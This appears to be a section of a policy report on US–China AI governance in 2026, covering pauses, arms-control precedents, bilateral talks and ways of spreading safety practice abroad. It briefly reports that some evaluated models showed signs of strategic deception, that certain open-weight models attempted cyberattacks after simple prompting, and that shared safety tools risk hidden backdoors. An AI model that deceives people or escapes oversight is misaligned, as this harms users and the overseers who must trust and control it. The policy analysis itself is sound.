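In all four cases, what the rival itself wanted predicts the result. The state showing restraint gave up little in 1969, and its restraint was easy to see in 1985, but neither was enough. Both still matter, because a state that gives up little can move first and survive disappointment, and one that can see what its rival is doing can discover in time that restraint has failed. The Soviet biological program, by contrast, stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades. Four cases that differ in many other ways cannot establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask what a rival wants before asking how impressive the gesture is.

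AI differs from all four cases in that the most capable systems have no obvious substitute, because a government would want them for so many purposes. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case in which major powers had held back a weapon of great military value unless something else could take its place. In 1963 the superpowers could still test underground, Nixon had nuclear weapons to rely on, and in 1991 both countries kept their long-range missiles.

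### Should the United States pause first?

Lifland's plan calls for an immediate American pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and research resumed, Lifland would look for ways to slow China down.

The plan follows some of Osgood's advice. The United States would announce the pause, invite a response and keep the option of reversing it. But the first step would be enormous. Axios reported in July 2026 that about 40 percent of the stock market depended on expectations about AI. A large sacrifice makes a signal more convincing, since a government that was not serious would be unlikely to make it. It also makes a second attempt much less likely if the first one fails. Companies could restart their research, but they would not automatically regain their lead.

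China would also have trouble checking the pause. It could see that American companies had stopped releasing new models, but they often work on a model for months before outsiders hear of it. Inspectors inside the companies would know more, but Beijing would have little reason to trust inspectors Washington had chosen. Chinese officials might suspect a hidden program, as Alibek and his colleagues did after 1969.

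Amodei wrote on December 6, 2026 that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but thought it worth trying. He considers it more realistic that democracies would constrain China with export controls and better security, while China limited its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party's power. Neither side would then have to trust the other. But tighter controls could also increase hostility, which the race models consistently link to greater risk.

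A company's restraint is a weak signal of what its government will do, so Beijing would be unwise to treat Anthropic's decision to pause pretraining as American policy. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's essay, which calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But President Trump has rejected calls for a pause, arguing that it would help China, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

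The main objection to an early pause is that it makes the race closer. A country with a large lead can stop when its systems become dangerous, but if it has already used up that lead, it may have to neglect safety at that point. The equation *s* = Δ/*e*, in which safety is the lead divided by hostility, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a seven-month lead lets the United States be 70 percent safe. If it pauses for six months and China is delayed by three, its lead shrinks to four months and it can be only 40 percent safe. To remain 70 percent safe, it would need the pause to reduce hostility by 43 percent as well.

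But the equation leaves out what researchers learn during the pause. If they find safety methods that don't slow development, the United States can be safer with a smaller lead. The lead also shrinks less if China depends heavily on American work. China may also feel less need to hurry once its rival has stopped. Even if China overtook the United States, it would have a lead of its own and could be more careful, though few Americans would want to rely on that.

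Waiting is also risky, because if the United States pauses only when its systems are about to become dangerous, it will have hardly any time to negotiate. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days because he already wanted much the same thing, but START took nine years, which would be far too long for AI.

A pause might also affect the terms of a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions. On that view, a pause that let China narrow the gap could make an agreement more acceptable to Beijing. But it would also shrink the lead that gives Washington its bargaining power. The United States could limit that loss by starting with a limited step and saying in advance what it wanted in return.

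The Cold War cases also support starting with something smaller than a full pause. For example, Washington could require all American developers to observe a 14-day waiting period for one year, publish evidence that they were complying, and state which Chinese measure it would accept as a match. By the earlier estimate, keeping the waiting period until superintelligence would shorten the lead by at most about five weeks, and the rule could lapse long before then if China did not respond. But Beijing might dismiss such a small gesture, as the Reagan administration dismissed a much larger one.

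Lifland could reply that there is no time for a year of small gestures if AI systems may soon escape human control. If he is right about the danger, that is a good argument for an immediate pause, but it depends on how long the pause would delay such systems. The history gives little reason to expect China to follow unless it already wants to stop.

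## Judge how far rival states want the same limits

In the Cold War cases, a superpower matched its rival's restraint when it already wanted much the same limit. China and the United States want some of the same limits on AI, but they compete over others, and each uses "safety" to cover some things the other does not consider dangerous.

### What each side stands to lose

| What is at stake | How the two states' interests relate | What still divides them |
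|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Both lose | How likely it is, and whose developers should slow down |
| Terrorist misuse | Both lose | China gains customers and influence from open-weight models |
| Accidental military escalation | Both lose | Each wants weapons that react faster than the other's |
| Economic advantage | Both can grow, but they compete for markets | Chips, market share and copied models |
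| Military advantage | One state's gain is mostly the other's loss | Almost everything except avoiding a war |
| Domestic political control | Mostly separate | China's government treats political speech as a safety problem |

Two states that would both lose from a catastrophe may still favor different policies. Suppose two governments each consider loss of control 20 times as bad as losing the AI race, and each believes that racing raises its own chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Each will race unless it thinks racing adds more than 1.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe (0.3 ÷ 20). If one estimates the added risk at 1 percentage point and the other at 5, the first will race and the second will hold back, although both fear the catastrophe equally. New evidence could end their disagreement because it is about facts.

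Each government may also think the danger comes mainly from the other. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, suggests that the Chinese Communist Party believes it has its own developers under control. The party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing has a real interest in American restraint but much less in its own.

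The two governments' interests differ least on terrorist misuse, because neither gains if a terrorist group obtains a biological weapon. In principle, they also share an interest in preventing accidental escalation, since both would lose from a war that began because an AI system misread a radar signal. But a weapon that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that both armies in Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit permission.

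Rival states' interests mostly conflict over military advantage, although even the stronger side has a reason not to frighten the weaker one too much. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives the example of Taiwan, which makes most of the chips that American AI companies use. If Beijing believed those companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. This scenario is speculative, but it is a reason to doubt that a larger lead always makes the leader safer.

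A government can censor its own chatbots without other countries' consent, so it seldom needs an international agreement to maintain political control. But China's concern with political control does affect what it wants from an agreement. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule. Beijing therefore has a selfish reason to prevent loss of control over AI, and that reason is more reliable than goodwill towards the United States.

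### Who pays for a shared limit

Two states can want the same result and still fail to agree because each wants the other to give up more. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If each country halved its computing power, that ratio would stay the same. If both accepted China's present total as a ceiling, the United States would give up about eight ninths of its computing power and China would give up nothing. Both deals would slow AI down, but the United States would strongly prefer the first and China the second.

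A limit on capability raises the same problem. With China seven months behind, a rule that both countries work at half speed would keep it behind for as long as the rule lasted, and Beijing could object that the rule was meant to do so. A rule that neither country may go beyond today's best American model would let China catch up, and Washington could object that this helps its rival.

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that governments bargain harder when they expect a deal to last, because they will live with its terms for longer. An AI agreement that might fix the balance of power for decades is therefore especially hard to negotiate, even if both sides badly want one. A temporary limit with a review date gives the two sides less to fight over.

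How much a rule hurts each country also depends on which activity it restricts. Limits on training mainly hurt the United States, because its companies are at the frontier, while limits on publishing weights mainly hurt China. A package with both limits would spread the burden more evenly than either alone.

### What China's rules cover

China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, but its binding rules are mostly about content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures apply only to services for the public in China, so they do not cover a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it internally, even though loss of control could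 begin at that stage.

A 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee describes how companies should carry out the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions that it should not answer. The list does not include the risk of an AI system evading its developer's control. Elsewhere, the document briefly advises companies to watch for systems that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons.

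The same committee says more about catastrophic risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The revised version covers systems that escape human control and models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no limits for frontier models.

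A country can strictly limit what chatbots say without preventing the release of models that will attack computer networks. Z.ai works under some of the world's strictest rules on chatbot speech, yet it published GLM-5.3, which would carry out such attacks after simple prompting. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted them. Chinese regulators either did not test for this ability or did not consider it a reason to block release.

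Still, China could adapt its content rules to other purposes. Its regulators can already keep a chatbot off the domestic market, and its companies are used to testing models before release. Beijing could probably add a test for help with biological weapons more quickly than Congress could pass a law.

Chinese scientists have begun to study catastrophic risks from AI. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a major state-backed institution, evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of frontier risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several might deceive people strategically. American developers had reached similar conclusions about their own models. This is good evidence that Chinese experts understand the danger, but much weaker evidence of what the government will do about it.

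At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness, which most observers took as support for open-weight models. He also said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the Center for American Progress. Some experts saw this as a hint that Beijing might restrict open-weight models if they became a security problem. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security has also called for a system to manage AI security risks. But Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many different ways, as the researcher Zilan Qian has noted, and by "security risks" a security ministry may mean political unrest as much as AI escaping human control.

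### What Washington wants

American officials have often described safety as an obstacle to winning. The AI Action Plan made "dominance" in a global race its main goal. Arbel and Tokson report that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, argued that the United States had more to fear from moving too slowly on military AI than from "imperfect alignment". In September 2026 President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said "whoever wins AI, wins".

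Washington also mixes safety with political content, though far less than Beijing does. The action plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from federal safety guidance. These changes do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and a Chinese official could reasonably question whether Washington considers them safety policy.

In 2026 the US administration acted more cautiously than its speeches suggested. According to the Center for American Progress, it created what amounts to a secret licensing system for frontier models. It applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which kept them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These steps cost American companies money. But the government has not published the rules of its "voluntary framework", so other countries cannot tell what the United States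 is limiting or for how long. Several groups have sued to obtain the rules.

The framework also exempts Chinese open-weight models, so an American company can face more restrictions at home than a Chinese one does. Officials considered acting against the Chinese models, but American technology companies that use them resisted. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, listed this among the main questions that the administration had not yet answered in July.

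Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, told an audience on September 8, "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause." The Center for American Progress notes that this could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change Washington's mind or that China is a convenient reason to do what Washington wants anyway. Trump's opposition to global rules makes the second reading more plausible. A Chinese government that wanted a mutual limit would have almost as much reason to doubt American sincerity as the American government has to doubt China's.

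### The talks of 2026

Before 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held only one official dialogue devoted to AI, in Switzerland late in Joe Biden's term. China Books Review's *Before parity* credits Biden with what may be the most important commitment so far, that only humans will control nuclear weapons. He and Xi confirmed it in November 2024, and both governments included it in their written accounts. The promise required little of them, since neither was planning to give AI that power.

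Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that they had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In July, officials reportedly began planning talks for September, which would be the first under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

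Bessent then proposed guardrails to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. American officials also suggested that companies in both countries police themselves and share information about AI cyberattacks. Around the start of September, Chinese state television published two conditions for talks. The two governments should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first show that its rules work on American companies, including through independent audits. The broadcaster also raised the idea of joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

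On September 12 Amodei published his first essay on pacing, which called for cooperation with China and for tighter limits on its access to chips. Beijing objected to the combination. Two days later Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News attributes the official reply to the Foreign Ministry, but *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that America sought "technological hegemony in AI". Stan may have merged two statements, because the Associated Press reported similar words from the Commerce Ministry as a response to the American advisory on distillation a few days earlier.

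Chinese experts gave more detailed objections. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic does have that commercial interest, but this doesn't make its warnings false. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power.

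When Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their governments then published matching commitments to an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. But the Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), put the next exchange "in November", while the White House wrote "by November". The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still called it AI.

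A channel is useful only if officials agree when to use it and answer when the other side calls. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The two countries' record is not encouraging, since China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two militaries also promised an agreement on crisis communication in September 2026, although the Chinese statement gave few details.

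Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that new American limits on chips had caused further friction. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control.

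The next day Bessent told CNBC that one of the trip's major achievements was the leaders' agreement that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that nobody should launch a *major* military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The broader version would restrict drones that choose their own targets, but the narrower one might allow them if a general had ordered the attack.

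| Commitment | Is it in both governments' written accounts? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Yes | How either side could check |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes | Whether it can decide anything |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes | Which incidents count |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions (November 2026) | No, only Bessent described it | Which decisions it covers |

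Voice of America reported that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Nothing in the table limits how fast either country develops AI or what its companies may release. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

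### Keeping dangerous AI from everyone else

Bessent's proposal about non-state actors fits a pattern from the Cold War. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union limited the spread of nuclear weapons by acting rather like a cartel. Each might have gained from letting a friendly state build a bomb, but would have lost when the other's friends did the same. So each held back its own allies, and together they pressured other states. A country that wanted nuclear weapons could no longer rely on one superpower to protect it from the other.

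In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Both countries pressed South Africa not to use it, and no test took place. The United States also pushed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their weapons programs. But the superpowers made exceptions when an ally mattered enough. In the 1980s the United States continued to support Pakistan, despite its nuclear program, because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

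The superpowers did all this while they were rivals with tens of thousands of warheads between them. China and the United States could likewise keep racing each other while cooperating to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, criminals and unstable governments. One attraction for Washington is that such a deal need not slow American companies.

Open-weight models make this kind of deal much harder. A state that exports a nuclear reactor chooses the buyer, can demand inspections and can stop supplying fuel. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, any government or criminal group can download them, and Moonshot cannot take them back. Publishing also brings customers and prestige to both Moonshot and China.

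Here is an invented example of when a deal might still be possible. Suppose publishing a certain model benefits China by 5, while misuse of it harms China by 3 and the United States by 4. Without a deal, China will publish the model because the benefit to China exceeds the harm to China, even though the total harm is 7. The United States should be willing to offer anything worth up to 4 to prevent the release, and China should accept anything worth more than 2, so both would gain from a bargain worth between 2 and 4.

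China would need no payment if its own losses from misuse rose above 5. This could happen as models improve, since a hacker anywhere can turn a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals and banks. Beijing might then restrict its most dangerous models for its own reasons, as Xi may have hinted in July. The export controls it drafted in October would give it some of the legal power to do so.

If the United States has to offer China something in return, chips are the obvious choice, but it may have to offer better ones than it wants to sell. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under license, because it wants to build its own. Relaxing export controls would also shrink the American lead. Washington might prefer to accept matching restrictions on American open-weight models, or to promise to warn China early about flaws that restricted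 American models find.

### States outside the two powers

Most governments will never train a frontier model, but a catastrophe could reach their citizens too. They share the interest in preventing loss of control and would lose little if development slowed. But some may object to limits on open-weight models. A country that cannot afford its own developer may consider a free Chinese model its best chance of having AI that no foreign company can switch off. It might see a deal between the United States and China to stop publishing weights as two rich states keeping the best tools for themselves.

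The nuclear powers answered the same complaint with a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, other states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. Those states still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. A similar bargain on AI would have to give poorer countries something valuable, such as cheap access to strong models running on monitored servers.

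China is already competing for these countries' support. It formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships give Beijing another reason to keep publishing models, since stopping suddenly would disappoint its new partners.

A few smaller states have more influence than their AI companies alone would give them. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and the Netherlands is the only source of the most advanced chipmaking machines. These states could help enforce a limit, or weaken it by refusing to cooperate. But the Cairo Review describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling partners in the existing controls, so Washington cannot assume they would help. The European Union could also support a deal by making compliance a condition of access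 to its market.

### Tests that separate real interest from talk

A government that wants a limit and one that only wants its rivals to accept it may give identical speeches. Their actions tell more, as long as an insincere government would be unlikely to act the same way. If an observer initially gives probability *p* that a government is sincere, the probability after seeing some action is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

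where *a* is the chance that a sincere government takes the action and *b* is the chance that an insincere one does. Suppose *p* is 50 percent. A speech that a sincere government gives 95 percent of the time and an insincere one 85 percent raises it only to 53 percent. An expensive restriction that a sincere government adopts half the time and an insincere one 5 percent of the time raises it to 91 percent. If the government does not adopt the restriction, the probability falls to about 34 percent.

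| Test | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does it accept costs? | Strict content rules, which also serve the party | Kept some frontier models off the market for weeks |
| Does it accept inspection? | State television suggested joint testing | Companies agreed to hire auditors, but the government's own rules are secret |
| Does it hold back where it hurts most? | It let companies publish Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | It rejects a pause |

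If a government had another reason to limit AI, the sacrifices it made to do so are weak evidence that it worries about catastrophe. The Chinese Communist Party would censor chatbots even if it cared nothing about catastrophe. Similarly, Washington may have restricted Mythos partly to keep a hacking tool away from China.

Accepting inspection is a better sign, because a government that plans to cheat has more to hide. Refusal is harder to interpret, because inspections that reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could attack, as Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). For instance, an inspector inside an AI data center might learn how to steal the model weights. A state that intends to keep its promise may therefore refuse inspection, but it could still show good faith by proposing a less intrusive method.

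The best test of whether a government wants limits on AI is whether it restrains its own developers when doing so would most weaken its position. Neither China nor the United States has done this. China could stop one of its companies from publishing an advanced model after tests showed that the model could help people make biological weapons. The United States could limit how fast its developers advance while China was only months behind. Either step would be stronger evidence than another summit statement about human control. Until then, each government should plan on the assumption that the other wants the danger reduced mainly through sacrifices by others.

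### Do the two states exaggerate their conflict?

Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is the wrong word because the contest has no finish line. A state with better AI gains a temporary advantage, which its rival soon copies. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model showed that the approach could work. They also expect AI companies to have trouble locking in customers, who can easily switch. If they are right, a country loses much less by being second than politicians claim, and both governments have room to be more cautious.

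They add that talk of a race can create one. Each government sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which political scientists call a *security dilemma*. Some people who promote the idea of a race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump "America Must Win the AI War".

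But even a temporary lead might be decisive in a short war. By the earlier estimate, a seven-month lead lets the leader's AI complete tasks almost four times as long as the follower's can. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting advantage, because technologies usually run into diminishing returns. But the length of tasks AI can complete has so far kept doubling every few months, so it would be risky for a government to count on diminishing returns.

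Some people who accept that the stakes are high still argue against racing. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in 2025 that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because cooperation would help both powers reach transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, the temptation to race was strongest when states were nearly level. A truce may therefore be most valuable when each side is also most tempted to break it.

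McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that agreement is close to impossible, whatever the two sides say they want. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large facilities, but they argue that inspectors checking an AI agreement would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which competitors will not grant. They also argue that countries cheat when their security is at stake, and the Soviet biological weapons program is evidence for this. They conclude that the United States should stay ahead and refuse binding limits.

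One piece of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that companies were refusing to give the new AI safety institutes early access to models, but the leading American developers now let CAISI test models before release. CAISI is part of those developers' own government, though, and letting in Chinese inspectors would be a far bigger step. McBride and Thierer also object that countries cannot agree on what "safe" or "fair" AI means. This is a good argument against a broad treaty on values, but a much weaker one against a narrow ban on, say, publishing models that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

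Some limits are harder to verify than others. A secret training run is hard to detect, and so is the quiet removal of a human approval step from a military system. Bessent's military agreement would therefore be very difficult to check even if both governments wrote it down. A promise not to publish certain weights is much easier to check, because anyone can download a newly published model and test it within days, without inspectors in either country. A government could still secretly pass weights to a friendly state, and testing would come too late to recall a published model, but it would reveal the broken promise before the next release.

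## Get safety practice adopted abroad

A follower can copy a leader's safety methods without signing any agreement. If it adopts them about as fast as it gains dangerous capabilities, the methods lower the risk from both countries.

In the earlier example of a careful leader (1 percent risk a year) and a careless follower seven months behind (10 percent), the total risk over three years was 24.8 percent. Suppose the leader's safety methods would also cut the follower's risk to 1 percent a year. If the follower adopts them as soon as it has the capability, the total risk falls to 5.3 percent. If it adopts them six months later, the total is 9.7 percent, and a year later, 13.9 percent. A 24-month halt by the leader that delayed the follower by 12 months gave 14.7 percent. In this example, a safety method that the follower adopts a year late therefore reduces risk slightly more than a two-year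 halt, and the leader keeps its whole lead. But the example assumes that a method this effective exists and works in another developer's systems.

### Publishing safety research

Publication is the simplest route, and it works best when a method also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots far more useful, so companies in the United States and China adopted it without pressure from governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of safety research that also makes AI more capable. The commercial benefit that helps such a method spread therefore also gives a leader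 in AI a reason to hesitate before publishing it.

Methods that only add to a developer's costs spread much less easily. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, notes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability as well as more research. For AI-generated sexual abuse material, it describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove.

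Leading Chinese companies already know much of this research. The consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it lists nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make some of the strongest Chinese open-weight models.

Bengio and colleagues argue that competitors can share some safety research with little harm to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. A serious accident anywhere can turn the public against the whole industry. That reasoning is weaker for harms that people don't trace to a particular model. Criminals who use an open-weight model to plan a cyberattack seldom disclose which model they used, so its developer may never face consequences for having skipped a safeguard.

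### Sharing methods directly with a rival

Some methods are too detailed or too sensitive to publish, but a leader might share them with one rival. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of doing so. Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It may help the rival more than the leader. Joint work may reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as how a country protects its power grid. And a partner may sabotage the work, for example by hiding a backdoor in a shared tool.

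They then compared four areas in which governments or researchers have proposed to cooperate.

| Area | Example | A serious risk | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a developer used for training | Inspectors learn how a data center is protected | Better |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A state shapes the rules to favor its own companies | Better |
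| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | The rival uses it to build harmful systems | Worse |
| Evaluations | Jointly testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The rival learns how to get more out of its own models | Worse |

Sharing evaluations is risky because testers look for ways to bring out a model's full ability. Testers found, for instance, that models solve many problems better when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built that instruction into some products. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets a developer who wants that skill measure progress. These risks vary within each area. Two countries could safely share software for running tests, or test together for bias, without revealing anything about weapons.

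The risk of a backdoor in verification tools is easier to manage. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

They assessed the risks of cooperation in each area but did not try to measure the benefits. Protocols are safe to share largely because they write down what everyone already knows. Sharing them could help a developer with poor routines but would do little for one that lacks a newly discovered way of controlling AI. The knowledge that would most improve a rival's safety may often be the riskiest to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is even more cautious, suggesting that the United States might avoid technical cooperation altogether and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead.

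### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States faced this choice in the early 1960s with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. It shared basic designs with the Soviet Union because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have started a war that destroyed both countries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

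By the 1990s, however, the locks were built deep into American warheads, and explaining them could have revealed how the warheads worked. The Clinton administration declined to share them with China, and the Bush administration withheld them from Pakistan after 2001, though it helped Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways. The United States gave Russia a great deal of help with nuclear security in the 1990s. By then, weapons scientists from the two countries knew each other, partly because they had measured nuclear tests together in 1988.

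In his 2024 study *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that decisions about sharing safety technology depend largely on how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple safety device by explaining the idea. Sharing a complex one requires long contact between experts who trust each other and know how to help without revealing secrets.

AI safety includes methods of both kinds. Like the idea of a lock, the advice to test an open-weight model without the filters that protect it on the developer's own servers can be stated in a sentence. A monitoring system designed around one company's frontier model is more like the later locks, because explaining it might reveal how the model works.

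American and Chinese experts are better placed to cooperate on AI than on nuclear security. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries, and that China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. In nuclear security, strategic competition has derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that held unofficial talks with Chinese experts near Beijing in July. If Ding is right that governments can't build trust quickly when they suddenly need to share something complicated, AI researchers need to keep up their contacts now.

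The precedent fits loss of control better than misuse. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want good locks, because a government wants to control its nuclear weapons. Any government or company would likewise prefer an AI system it can control. A safeguard that stops strangers from misusing a model benefits its developer much less, and may drive away customers.

### Making market access depend on compliance

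Rules for a large market can also spread abroad, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the *Brussels effect*. A foreign company has to follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and it may then follow them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two.

Suppose the EU requires a safety test that costs a developer $20 million, and European sales would bring the developer $300 million in profit. The developer will run the test, and because it needs to do so only once, customers in Brazil or Japan get a tested model too. If the EU also requires a filter that would cost the developer $100 million in sales elsewhere, and a separate European version costs $10 million, the developer will use the filter only in Europe. Conditions on access to a large market should therefore spread testing and safer training more effectively than filters, which a company can switch on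 or off by country.

Some companies may leave the market instead. Tencent, a large Chinese developer, has released several open-weight models under a license that does not apply in the EU. This exclusion may reduce its legal exposure, but Europeans can still download the weights. A company that gives its models away also has less European revenue to lose than one that sells access.

The EU's influence does not extend to systems that companies never offer there. If a developer in California or Hangzhou uses a new model only for its own research, it has not put the model on the European market and does not have to give the EU a risk assessment. The rules cover a model's development only if the company plans to sell the model in Europe. Loss of control could start with an internal system that the rules don't cover.

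The AI Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even without that exclusion, the EU would have little influence over a foreign army, because an army doesn't need access to the European market.

Other governments can also push back. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the Trump administration lobbied against the AI Act and threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules that hurt American companies. Such a threat can make strict enforcement cost Europe more than the fines cost the companies.

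### Setting standards that others copy

Voluntary safety standards can spread abroad. In 2023, leading American companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House. Later that year, the Group of Seven published a code of conduct for AI developers. A former White House adviser says in Kraus's piece that the code was "built heavily upon" those commitments. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments released by a government think tank.

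China's official guidance has also moved closer to Western concerns. In September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which has a new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that the pace and direction of progress might escape human control. That month, Amodei gave much the same reason for slowing down. The framework is still only guidance, though, and makes innovation the top priority.

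Written standards are easy to copy because they take few resources to adopt and commit nobody to much, but governments can abandon them just as easily. Kraus found that the Group of Seven's 2025 statement on AI, issued two years after its code of conduct, did not contain the word "safety." Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies also often use standard-setting to favor their own products, although the researchers think Chinese abuse of the process is the exception.

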